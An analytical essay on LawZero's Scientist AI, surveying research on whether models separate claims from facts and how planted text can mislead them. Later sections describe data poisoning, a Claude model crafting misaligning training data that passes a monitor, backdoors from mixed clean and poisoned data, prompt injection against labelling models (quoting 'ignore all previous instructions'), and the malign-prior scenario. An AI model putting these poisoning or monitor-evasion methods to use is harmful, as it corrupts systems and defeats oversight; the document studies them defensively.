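In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that safety doesn't require a full solution to ELK, and that a system may sometimes leave out information it has as long as its confident statements are true.

In this argument, a statement counts as "true" if the system gives it a probability close to one, "false" if the probability is close to zero, and "unknown" if it is in between. The system trains on statements that are certainly true or false, such as proven theorems. With enough data and computation, it should learn to correctly label other statements that follow from the data, but it may not generalize very far. At worst, Bengio said, it would confirm only what people could have worked out, and answer "unknown" to things it had deduced by better methods. People would lose some useful knowledge,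 but they could trust every confident answer. A guardrail could then block any action whose safety was unknown.

Most questions about harm have no certain answer, so Bengio added a step in which the system judges statements about probability. A statement such as "the posterior probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is definitely true or false even when "this action will cause harm" is uncertain, because the prior and the data determine the posterior. With enough computation, the system could get such statements right, and users could rely on its probabilities.

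This is persuasive for mathematics and code, where a proof or a test can settle what counts as true, but it doesn't help with the ten speakers. In that case, a system that uses "X is true" to mean the consensus gives odds of 6 trillion to 1, so it classes X as "true" when it should answer "unknown". The system is answering a different question from the one the user had in mind. It isn't withholding anything, and it isn't lying in LawZero's sense, because its answer serves no hidden purpose. Asking for an interval doesn't fix the problem, because the interval is for the probability of the same misnamed variable.

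So the asymmetry Bengio relies on holds only if "X is true" already has the right meaning. In the vault example, when the tampering is too clever for people to detect, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe rather than giving no answer.

Bengio and colleagues also reply that errors of meaning would be dangerous only if they were coordinated. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users before severe harm resulted. If one in a hundred Predictors with a similar training loss makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10 to the power of −20,000. They call this figure illustrative and say their theorem doesn't assume independence.

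When the meaning of a statement changes, independence between errors fails completely. If "this reply will harm the user" comes to mean "people would agree that this reply will harm the user", the guardrail will pass every harmful reply whose danger people overlook. All 10,000 mistakes then have one cause, and no hidden plan is needed to coordinate them. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic error of this kind would be dangerous, but argue that Predictors with such an error must be rare and that nothing in training favours them. With the ten speakers, however, the consensus meaning fits the text as well as any other, so training could favour it because it predicts well. Their calculation also measures danger by the exact posterior probability of harm, so it will miss the error if "harm" has the wrong meaning in the posterior itself.

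Bengio was asked in 2025 which part of the plan might be hardest, and he mentioned that the meaning of the latent variables might drift. He had arguments that it shouldn't, but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the variables' meanings match a normal language model's interpretation of them. Such tests would detect a variable whose meaning had become strange, but would be much less likely to detect one that meant "people would agree that X", because a normal language model learned to use words by imitating people.

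Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper proposes tests that address the problem more directly. They would give the system pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a claim or about somebody making it, and check that its answers stay consistent when the claim is translated or combined with others. A system that gave the same probability to "X is true" and "people would agree that X" would fail if people were wrong about some of the questions. The testers would have to know the right answers to those questions, and the system must not have been able to learn them from people who had noticed the mistake.

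## What experiments show about separating claims from facts

No trained Scientist AI exists to test, but researchers have run related experiments on ordinary language models, which learned by imitating human text. Some experiments test whether a model can distinguish "someone said X" from "X", and others test whether it can use information about who said it. Several of the results suggest that labelling the data may not be enough.

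### Asking about a belief and asking about a fact

To turn text into communication acts, a system has to register what a person claims, whether or not the claim is true. Language models are worse at this when the claim is false. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) told models "I believe that X" and then asked whether the speaker believed X. The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true, but the models gave it less often when X was false. They did better when asked about a third person's beliefs, which is mildly encouraging because communication acts are in the third person.

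The version published in 2025 tested 24 models on 13,000 questions, according to a news summary by Science Media Centre Spain. The newest models were over 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, so a lack of factual knowledge doesn't explain the failure.

A follow-up paper, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026), found a better explanation. It tested ten open-weight models on 1,000 statements, half of them false, in 18 phrasings. With "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points less often when the statement was false. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. But with "I seriously doubt", they were right 14 points more often when the statement was false. This pattern makes sense if the models were actually answering whether the speaker was right, since a speaker who doubts a false statement is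 right and one who believes it is wrong.

The models' written reasoning supports this. In a sample, 43% of the reasoning checked whether the statement was true, which nobody had asked. When the statement was false, this reasoning led to the correct answer only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts, accuracy on false statements rose from 48% to 81% for four phrasings such as "I believe" and "I think". Telling the models to check facts lowered it to 37%. So the models can separate what a speaker claims from what is true, but by default they often judge whether the statement is true instead of answering the question.

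This is the opposite of the mistake that would undermine the Scientist AI, which is to answer a question about a fact with what people believe. But it shows that a clearly worded question about a belief doesn't guarantee an answer about the belief, and the same could be true of a question about a fact. The statements were also clearly true or false, so on the questions about facts, a model that reported what a well-informed person would say would do just as well as one that reported the truth.

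The result matters more directly for the plan to have existing language models label who said what. A labeller with this habit would make most of its mistakes on false claims, which most need to be recorded as claims. An instruction would help, but even with one the models got about a fifth of the false beliefs wrong. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models, which may do better. Asking people whether they believe what they just said is also a stranger task than labelling a web page.

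### Training on documents that are false

A model may handle a claim correctly in a prompt but still absorb it as fact during training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply a model takes in false claims from its training documents. For each claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, as if the claim were true. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that had already learned the usual facts, to predict the text.

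After training on each of 24 false claims, the model usually acted as if the claim were true. For example, it used the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven. It mostly kept to the claim even when told that it had just trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or when another model argued against the claim over four turns. Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model trained on an inverse-cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

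Thousands of documents that look independent and agree with each other are normally good evidence, so it would be unfair to call the model gullible for becoming confident in what they claim. Here, though, a single process generated them all from one description, like the twenty web pages copied from one source. A Bayesian system that didn't consider that the documents might share a source would become confident too.

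Slocum and colleagues found a more worrying result in a variation that added "this is false" labels. The labels weakened the model's belief only in egregious claims, such as the one about gravity, and made little difference for more plausible falsehoods.

One likely reason is the training objective. Next-token prediction rewards the model for predicting the sentences that follow a label, and the reward is the same whether the label marks them as true or false. The objective doesn't require the model to infer what the label implies about cakes. A communication act is also a kind of label, so rewriting the training data as communication acts and then training in the usual way might achieve very little.

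The Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this by changing the objective as well, so that the Predictor has to use the truth of a claim to explain why somebody wrote it. If documents with a warning label usually contain falsehoods, the correct posterior for a claim in one of them is lower. The experiment with labels therefore supports Bengio's view that next-token training is the wrong way to learn facts from claims, but it offers no evidence that the proposed replacement works.

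### Whether it helps to know the source

Bengio and colleagues want each communication act to include its source, so that the system can give more weight to reliable sources. In one test of whether models already do this, Slocum and colleagues rewrote their false documents in several ways. One version attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another to believable fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations. The model learned the false claims equally well from all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Whether the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim clearly mattered much more than who made it.

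An earlier experiment suggested the opposite. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained models on definitions of made-up names, each marked with one of two meaningless tags. Only one tag marked definitions that agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training data. When the models trained on new definitions, they made more use of those with that tag.

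The two results can both be right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags had a track record in the training data, so paying attention to them helped the models predict the answers. The famous institutions in the false documents had only a reputation, and paying attention to it didn't help the model predict anything. If this explanation is correct, adding names and affiliations to records won't do much by itself. The dataset also has to contain cases where the system can check what a source says, and the training has to reward it for noticing which sources are right. The anchors in a Scientist AI's dataset could allow such checks in subjects that have them.

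#### Web addresses in training

In the largest experiment with source labels, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. The models had to predict only the text. For the last 10% of training, the researchers left out the domains so that the models would also work without them.

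A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% across ten tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so source labels cut the data needed by a third. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, but they found gains with three collections of web text and four model sizes.

The labels could also be used to choose a speaker. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, before the questions in a test of common sense, the model got 60.9% right. It got 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Even invented addresses could help if they sounded suitable.

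Gao and colleagues also replaced the addresses with hashes, meaningless strings that were the same for every document from a given site. The benefit remained, so they concluded that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. This makes it doubtful that the model had learned which sites to believe, since a model can learn how each site writes without ever comparing what the sites say with the facts. Grouping is still useful for contextualization, because a system can only estimate how reliable a source is if it can tell which records came from it. The test also suggests that the names of sources needn't mean anything to the system in advance.

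In the same experiments, a model that saw addresses throughout training did much worse on questions without one. It scored 28.8% on a set of difficult school science questions, compared with 42.7% for a model trained in the ordinary way. The Scientist AI would face a similar change of format in subjects such as history, where nearly all its records would name a source but its users would ask about the claim alone. Bengio and colleagues intend the truth variable to prevent this problem by giving the Predictor practice with claims without sources during training. The drop in Gao and colleagues' experiment suggests that this practice is necessary.

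#### Sources described in a prompt

A model can also learn about a source from its prompt. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tests this most directly. It gave four models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer from a source that the prompt described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table shows how often the source misled each model, by the paper's measure.

| Model | Source "correct 20% of the time" | Source "correct 50% of the time" | Source "correct 90% of the time" |
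|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Following a wrong answer isn't always a mistake. Suppose that a model is 90% sure of answer A on a question with four options, and thinks the other three equally likely. A source that is right 90% of the time then says B. If B is correct, the source says so with probability 0.9. If A is correct, the source picks B by mistake with probability 0.1/3. The odds of B to A are

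(0.1/3 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.1/3) = 1

so the model should be exactly torn between them. If the source is right only half the time, the odds fall to one in nine. Gemma's figures have roughly this shape. GPT's low figures could be reasonable if it was very sure of its own answers. Qwen's are harder to defend, because the source misled it about as often whatever the prompt said about the source's reliability.

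Models tend to prefer sources with a better reputation, even when they aren't given any figures. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found clear rankings of sources when two of them gave conflicting information, even when the models could decline to answer. But repetition can interfere with these preferences, so the paper proposes further training to stop claims from gaining weight when they are repeated. This correction is right for copied web pages but wrong for independent witnesses, so a system has to estimate where the claims came from to know whether to apply it.

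According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), Learn2Discern, a benchmark built on real news outlets, distinguishes between misjudging an outlet's reliability and judging it correctly but not using that judgement in the answer. Learn2Discern also points to a problem with giving each source a single rating, because a source's credibility depends on the claim. One rating would not suit a physicist who also writes about history, for example. In the Scientist AI, a failure to use a correct estimate should show up as an inconsistency between the Predictor's answers, which training should penalise. Misjudging how reliability carries over from one subject to another is harder to fix, because the answers could be consistent and still wrong.

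### Looking for truth inside the network

If a network has an internal signal for whether a claim is true, separate from what a speaker would say, researchers could use it to check the network's answers. They usually search for such a signal with a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input. They train the probe on statements they know to be true or false, then apply it to new ones.

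Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false answers to quiz questions and applied it to the claims they had implanted. The probe mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, except when the claims were egregious. The results were similar when they hadn't trained the model on a claim and had only given it instructions that argued for the claim. Models given only such instructions often abandoned the claim when challenged. So the probe may have detected what counts as true in the current conversation, which is close to what a speaker in that conversation would say.

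They also ran a stricter test, in which they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to separate the false from the true. They tested each probe on a topic it had not trained on. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data and three of the five dated before.

Even the successes are hard to interpret. The documents written for the experiment contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and one probe relied partly on features linked to how normal a text seems. That probe may have detected some false claims from the documents' style rather than from any sign that the model disbelieved the claims.

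If a model had only ever seen false documents about a plausible claim, no probe could be expected to find the truth, since even a perfect Bayesian would have been misled. The more important case is a model that has the information needed to correct the speaker. Mallen and colleagues created this case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) by training models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question and to answer correctly otherwise. Probes could usually recover the right answer from the middle of the network even while the model was giving Bob's wrong one.

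This is the best evidence here that a network can represent a fact separately from what a particular speaker would say about it. The evidence is limited because the models had been trained to give the correct answers in other contexts, and that training favored keeping those answers available. The probes also had to be trained on examples with known answers.

Without examples labelled true or false, a method that searches a language model for a feature tracking truth can find one that tracks an opinion. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) examined a method that looks for any internal feature that behaves as truth should, for instance by taking opposite values for a statement and its negation. When the prompts included a character's opinion, the method often found that opinion instead of the truth. Opinions also reverse when a statement is negated,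 so the method could not distinguish the two.

This result matters for semantic anchoring because the opinion of one consistent character passes many of the same checks as the truth. The Scientist AI's truth variable also has to fit measurements and help explain what many speakers say, which should at least rule out the opinion of any one character.

The signal could also be about the speaker. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi and colleagues found that a probe could predict whether a model's answer would be truthful before the model produced it. They suggested that the model infers what kind of person is talking and answers as that person would. If so, part of what looks like a representation of truth is a representation of truthful people, as one would expect from a model that imitates people.

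It is also difficult to check whether a probe works. Researchers can implant a false belief in a model and see if the probe finds it, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that they then have to establish that the model really took in the belief, using essentially the same techniques they would use for any other belief. For example, the model used the inverse-cube law for one task and rejected it in another.

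Anybody can query the Scientist AI's Predictor for the probability of a statement, so the system doesn't depend on probes. Its developers would still want to know whether that probability reflects everything the network has learned. If they used probes to check, they would need anchors for the probes as well as for the Predictor.

### Finding the false steps in an argument

*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025), from a group that includes Bengio and others at LawZero, reports the experiment closest to the Scientist AI's treatment of claims. The method takes a chain of reasoning that may contain false statements, leaves the statements unchanged, and gives each one a hidden variable for whether it is true. Contextualization separates claims from facts in the same way for human assertions.

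The method, *Veracity Search*, works backwards from the right answer. Suppose the question is whether a certain well contains arsenic, and the reasoning has two statements: "Deep wells here never contain arsenic" and "This well is deep." A laboratory has found arsenic in the well, so the right answer is yes. There are four ways to label the two statements true or false. A language model assigns each labelling a probability without seeing the answer, then assigns a probability to the right answer given that labelling. The labelling's score is the product of these two probabilities. The numbers in the table are invented.

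| "Deep wells never contain arsenic" | "This well is deep" | Probability of these labels | Probability of arsenic, given the labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| False | True | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| True | False | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| False | False | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 |

The scores add up to 0.171. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first statement is false is (0.100 + 0.020)/0.171, or about 0.70, up from 0.25 before the laboratory result.

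Checking every labelling is easy with two statements, but 13 statements have 8,192 possible labellings. Veracity Search therefore starts from a reasonable guess, picks a statement at random and tries changing its label. It accepts the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one, so that the search doesn't get stuck too early. In the example, a search at "false, true" would move to "false, false" one time in five. Kim and colleagues usually made the search less likely to accept changes that lowered the score as it went on.

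The experiments used four small language models to test the method on logic puzzles about invented creatures, school maths and common-sense questions. Errors were introduced into correct reasoning. In the alternative methods, the same models were asked directly which steps were false and were also given the right answer.

| Task | Steps judged correctly by Veracity Search | Steps judged correctly by the best alternative |
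|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 91–96% | 54–69% |
| School maths | 61–75% | 57–70% |
| Common sense | 84–94% | 51–70% |

The ranges cover the four models. Veracity Search beat every alternative with every model on all three tasks, though by much less in maths.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the gains in maths were smaller because, even when a step in a calculation is known to be wrong, one still has to redo the calculation to judge the later steps.

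Outside an experiment, nobody has the right answer in advance, so Kim and colleagues used the labels from Veracity Search to train a model that judges reasoning steps without that answer. On logic puzzles, this model judged about 95% of the steps correctly, even in puzzles longer or shorter than those it had trained on. A language model with 8 billion parameters solved 54% of the shorter puzzles when it relied on reasoning that contained errors, which is close to guessing. After the trained model found the false steps and reversed them, the language model solved 87%.

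This result supports one part of LawZero's approach. Treating a statement as something somebody produced, and its truth as a separate variable, worked much better than asking a language model for its opinion of each step. Training on 5,000 puzzles with known answers was enough for the system to judge new puzzles without being given the answers.

However, the errors were much easier to find than the ones people make. Most were artificial, and the results for naturally occurring errors are preliminary. In the logic puzzles, the question contains all the facts needed to find a false step. A shared misconception is harder to find because it also affects which answers people consider right. If doctors in 1975 had supplied the "right" answers about ulcers, the search would have favored labels that fitted the stress theory. All the probabilities also came from language models trained to imitate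 human text, so the method relied on what those models had learned about which statements lead to which answers.

A harder test would be to train a model only on text from before a certain year and ask it about mistakes that people corrected later. For example, testers could use medical texts from before the 1980s and check what probability the model gives to the theory that stress causes ulcers. But if those texts contained no results that the theory explained badly, even a good Bayesian system would be right to accept it, so the model's failure to spot the error would be little evidence about its design. The testers would have to search the old texts for evidence that people at the time had overlooked.

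### The tests LawZero proposes

Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing questions about a claim with questions about somebody making it, and checking whether facts are central to the explanations the Explainer proposes. They also suggest testing the Predictor in subjects where it has seen claims mostly as communication acts. In these subjects, the truth variable has the least direct evidence to fix its meaning. As of late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no results from such tests.

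Nguyen and Salim come closest, because they asked some models both whether a statement was true and whether the user believed it. One model with 9 billion parameters was right about the facts 85% of the time and about the beliefs 63%. But the beliefs belonged to one user, who had just stated them. A test of the Scientist AI would have to compare the truth of a claim with what people in general, or well-informed people, would say about it.

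The choice of questions would matter a great deal. If the consensus is right on 90% of claims, a system that always reports the consensus will score about 90% on a random sample. Of 1,000 such questions, only about 100 would distinguish it from a system that reports the truth. A useful test would therefore include many claims that are popular but false or unpopular but true, and report the score on those separately.

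Bengio and colleagues don't intend to start the Predictor from a pre-trained language model, because their guarantees rely on it learning from enough contextualized data. Nearly all the models in these experiments did start that way, and even the ones that Gao and colleagues trained from scratch learned by next-token prediction. Some of the models' failures may therefore come from their training rather than from a general difficulty in separating claims from facts. For instance, training assistants to correct their users could explain why models check facts when asked about beliefs. The successes may not carry over to the Predictor either. Veracity Search relied on a language model's general knowledge, which a new Predictor would have to acquire from its own records.

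Fine-tuned language models could still provide some evidence, and the false documents about cakes would be good material for an experiment. One copy of a model could train on the documents as they are. Another could train on them as communication acts, with the Scientist AI's objective and a few records of real baking. If the second copy gave a low probability to 450°F being the usual baking temperature but still predicted that the documents would recommend it, it would have learned what the writers claimed without treating those claims as true.

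## Speakers who write to mislead the learner

Slocum and colleagues wrote their false documents about cakes to see what a model would learn from them. Someone with worse motives could write similar documents and put them on the web. Unlike a mistaken villager, such a writer chooses words for their effect on the learner, and will change them if the learner becomes harder to fool.

### What an interested party can tell a listener

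Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much a listener can learn from such messages. In their model, the speaker knows something the listener doesn't and sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the speaker in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

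Suppose a seller knows the quality of some water on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a buyer pays a price equal to the quality they expect. The seller wants a price 0.1 above the true quality, and minds a price above that target as much as one below it, because badly cheated buyers come back angry. The buyer can't rely on an exact figure from this seller. If the buyer took such figures at face value, a seller with water of quality 0.5 would say 0.6. Once the buyer learned to subtract 0.1, the seller would add more.

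Two words can still carry some information. Suppose sellers call water below 0.3 "poor" and everything else "good", and buyers pay the average quality for each word, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A seller with water of exactly 0.3 would like to get 0.4, which is halfway between the two prices, so either word suits them equally. Sellers with better water do best by saying "good" and those with worse water by saying "poor", so nobody gains by misusing the words. With these numbers, no system of three or more words would be stable. If the seller wanted only 0.02 too much, up to five words could be stable, and at 0.25 or more the buyer would learn nothing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything when the two sides share interests, and the messages carry no information when one side's gain is the other's loss.

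A speaker model with fixed error rates treats people's statements as noisy measurements. It could learn from experience that "good" means anything above 0.3, but that meaning depends on what sellers want and how buyers respond, so rates estimated from sellers talking to buyers may be wrong for sellers writing for an AI that millions of people consult.

### The seller who always says "safe"

A simpler seller says "safe" whether or not the well is safe. A visitor who knows the seller's motive therefore stays at the prior of 0.5, as in the village where everybody sells the water. But a visitor who mistakes the seller for an ordinary villager, who says "safe" 95% of the time when the well is safe and 60% of the time when it isn't, raises the probability that the well is safe to 0.61.

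Now suppose several people answer, and the visitor thinks they are equally likely to be all ordinary villagers or all working for the seller. They all say "safe".

| People who all say "safe" | Visitor sure they are villagers | Visitor unsure | Visitor sure they work for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

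The unsure visitor grows more confident that the well is safe until the sixth answer, then less confident. Even if the well were safe, about five villagers in 100 would have shrugged, so a hundred identical answers suggest that somebody arranged them.

A cleverer seller would therefore have about five of the hundred shrug. The answers would then look exactly like those of honest villagers at a safe well, and the visitor's posterior would end up at about 0.67. More answers of this kind wouldn't move it any further, because the only remaining doubt is the visitor's initial suspicion that the seller might be behind them.

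A speaker can also exploit a track record. They might describe 99 wells correctly to be believed about the hundredth, where they sell the water. A system that rates the speaker as 99% reliable would multiply the odds for that last claim by 99, although it was the only claim the speaker had a reason to lie about.

### Planted text under each design

A dataset might contain 50 answers about whether the well is safe. Five come from real villagers, who all said they didn't know. The seller wrote the other 45 under invented names, and they all say "safe".

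An imitator answers "safe" 90% of the time. A Bayesian system that treats all 50 as independent villagers does worse, putting the odds that the well is safe at about 29,000 to one. If it could identify the 45 that came from the seller, it would ignore them, and the five shrugs would give odds of about 33,000 to one against the well being safe. Recording who said what can therefore help enormously, but only if the system also infers why they said it.

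Usually it would have to guess. Let it compare two explanations, one in which the well is safe and all the answers are genuine, and one in which the well is unsafe and three quarters of the answers are planted. In the second, one would expect 90% of the answers to be "safe", as they are. The answers favour this explanation, but only by

(0.90/0.95)^45 × (0.10/0.05)^5 ≈ 2.8

to one. If the system started out thinking that planting on this scale happens once in 100 cases, it still concludes that the well is safe, at odds of about 35 to one. Details of the records could reverse this. If all 45 accounts opened on the same day, and that is a thousand times more likely with planting, the odds become about 28 to one against. A careful seller would open the accounts on different days.

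If the system gave less weight to what every speaker says, it would learn less from honest people, and anyone who wanted to discredit a true claim could plant clumsy fakes in support of it.

#### Evidence from current models

People already have reasons to plant text for AI systems. Some researchers suspect that the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites with few human visitors, publishes articles mainly for language models to pick up.

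An attacker may not need to plant much text. A 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a small number of documents could affect a model of any size (Fortune, 2025). Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean millions of documents. The effect tested was harmless, since the documents only made models produce gibberish.

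Screening the data offers only limited protection. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. The Claude model could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded. Like the seller, a writer who can see how the learner judges text can write to suit it. The exercise was deliberately one-sided, and such a monitor is only one of Anthropic's several defences.

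Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that it may not be possible to judge a record on its own. Some poisoned examples had little or no effect when a model trained only on them. When the researchers added clean examples of the same kind, the model learned a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears mainly when a particular cue is present. In one experiment, the share of misaligned answers given with the cue rose from about 7% to 16%. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast that lets the model link the behaviour to the cue. Otherwise, nothing in the data separates the cue from the task, and training tends to link the behaviour to the task.

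LawZero might reply that we should expect all this from imitators. The data that got past the monitor were mostly fiction and role-play, and a Scientist AI would record only that somebody wrote a story. But Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier, which doesn't imitate anybody's writing. The effect may come from how networks fit data in general, in which case a network trained to approximate a posterior could show it too, though nobody has tested this.

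### What contextualization protects against

Bengio and colleagues expect their design to be partly robust against two kinds of planted text. One is *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides an instruction in a document, hoping that an AI reading it will obey. This works on assistants because they receive instructions and documents as the same kind of text. The Scientist AI represents the document as a communication act. As LawZero explains, the words "ignore all previous instructions" are then just a fact about what someone wrote, and the Predictor isn't trained to follow instructions anyway.

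This is a good argument about orders, but most planted text contains claims instead, and a system that learns from testimony has to let claims affect its beliefs. The protection is weaker against this second kind of planted text, *data poisoning*. A poisoned record is evidence only that some source produced an utterance, and the system has to weigh the truth of the claim against other explanations of why the source produced it. With the 45 invented villagers, the odds favored the claim by 35 to one.

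The formal results don't cover speakers who write to mislead the learner. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has selected the data to bring about a particular effect once the system is in use, and they don't analyze how to exclude such attacks. They think selecting data this way would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but an attacker would do it deliberately. It would probably be difficult for the dataset as a whole, though it looks much easier for a single topic with 50 records.

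A speaker can mislead a learner by choosing which true records to publish. Suppose a seller tests an unsafe well 20 times with a kit that gives the right result 80% of the time. Four tests wrongly come out clean, and the seller publishes only those. Each clean result is four times as likely if the well is safe, so together the four favor a safe well by 4^4, or 256, to one. All 20 results would have favored an unsafe well by about 17 million to one. The four published readings are genuine measurements, so they could properly go into the dataset as facts.

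Economists have also studied this situation. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* defines *verifiable disclosure* as communication in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. A listener who knows how many tests there were, or what the seller wants, can allow for the missing results. The Scientist AI could do so through its selection variables, but only if it considers the theory that the seller threw 16 results away. Otherwise, applying the safety theorem won't reveal the problem, because the theorem's measure of danger is calculated from a posterior based on the seller's four tests.

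### Attacking the contextualizer

Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that an attack could target the contextualizer itself. This may well be the most attractive target, because once the contextualizer files a single claim about the well as a fact, no later evidence can change it. The seller needed 45 invented villagers to produce odds of 29,000 to one, and more evidence could still change those odds.

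The plan for a first version, as Bengio described it to 80,000 Hours, makes this worse. If existing language models label the data, the labellers, unlike the Predictor, will follow instructions, sometimes including injected ones. Text that cannot control the Predictor might still cause a labeller to classify it as a measurement. A writer who could practise against the labeller, as the Claude model practised against its monitor, would be more likely to succeed.

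Proofs and program outputs are much easier to protect from forgery than measurements, because the contextualizer can recheck a proof or rerun a program, whoever supplied it. It can't repeat last year's reading from a well, so it has to trust whoever reported the reading, and a forger can imitate a laboratory's report. The cautious policy is to file every outside reading as a communication act, but the system would then have fewer anchors in the subjects where it can't generate its own.

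If the finished system can look things up, writers can still mislead it after training, so any new document must also pass through contextualization before the Predictor uses it. An attacker can wait until somebody asks about the well, and needs to get only one page into the search results.

### A hidden author behind all the data

In the most extreme case, a strategic author is responsible for everything the system has ever observed. Every record so far is exactly what an ordinary world would produce, but only because the author wants to gain the system's trust before misleading it tomorrow. This theory fits the data as well as the ordinary one does, so only the prior can make it less probable. A prior that gives more weight to shorter descriptions would probably do so, because describing a world and a schemer takes longer than describing a world alone.

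In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this expectation may be wrong for the *universal prior*, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Some very short programs describe simple laws of physics for a whole universe. Intelligent beings might evolve there without making the program any longer, because they follow from the physics. They might realize that someone elsewhere could be using their universe as a theory to predict data. They could then try to influence that person's decisions by making their universe output a perfect copy of the data up to some important moment, and then something that serves their own ends.

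The ordinary theory may not be shorter, because it also has to specify which tiny part of our universe is the dataset, and a hard drive on Earth is hard to point to. In a comment on *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano argued that a civilisation could deliberately put its message somewhere far easier to find, such as in star-sized patterns of matter. If the civilisation had only a 1% probability of deciding to try, that would add about 7 bits to the theory. Suppose that pointing to our dataset takes 300 bits, and that pointing to the message takes 200, including the decision to try and the choice of whom to mislead. The theory with hidden authors then gets 2^100 times as much weight, if the two sets of physical laws are equally simple. These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on whether the real ones are anything like them.

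A critic in the same discussion objected that the beings can't know how their universe produces its output. The critic's example has 80 unknown output instructions with three options each, which makes 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. The critic argued that intelligence doesn't help anyone guess at random. Christiano replied that the beings could ignore any output rules they couldn't influence and target many of the others at once. The two disagreed about how likely those rules were.

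Others have questioned whether this is an attack at all. If good reasoning leads to the conclusion that we may be in somebody's simulation, perhaps we should believe it too. Cole Wyeth used to hold a view like this, but describes a partial change of mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the universal prior isn't essential to the problem. If so, choosing a different prior may not avoid it.

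Limited computing power makes the exotic version much less worrying in practice, because no neural network can simulate a universe to see what its inhabitants do. Hidden authors would need a way to predict the data with less computation than the system that is using them. A commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* thought this quite possible, since nearly every problem can be solved in faster and slower ways.

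#### LawZero's reply

The Scientist AI's prior also strongly favours short programs. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues discuss malicious explanations and argue that if a theory with a malicious agent came to dominate the posterior, people could find out by asking the system to explain the data. The guardrail would also block more actions in that case, because a theory that correctly describes a malicious agent gives a high probability to the harm the agent will do.

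This approach works well for an agent inside the world that the theory describes. If the system is confident that a seller is hiding arsenic, it is also confident that people who drink the water will fall ill. The approach does not work well for Christiano's authors, because they control the theory's predictions. They would arrange for the theory to predict that a certain action will cause no harm, so the more weight the theory has, the lower the estimated harm.

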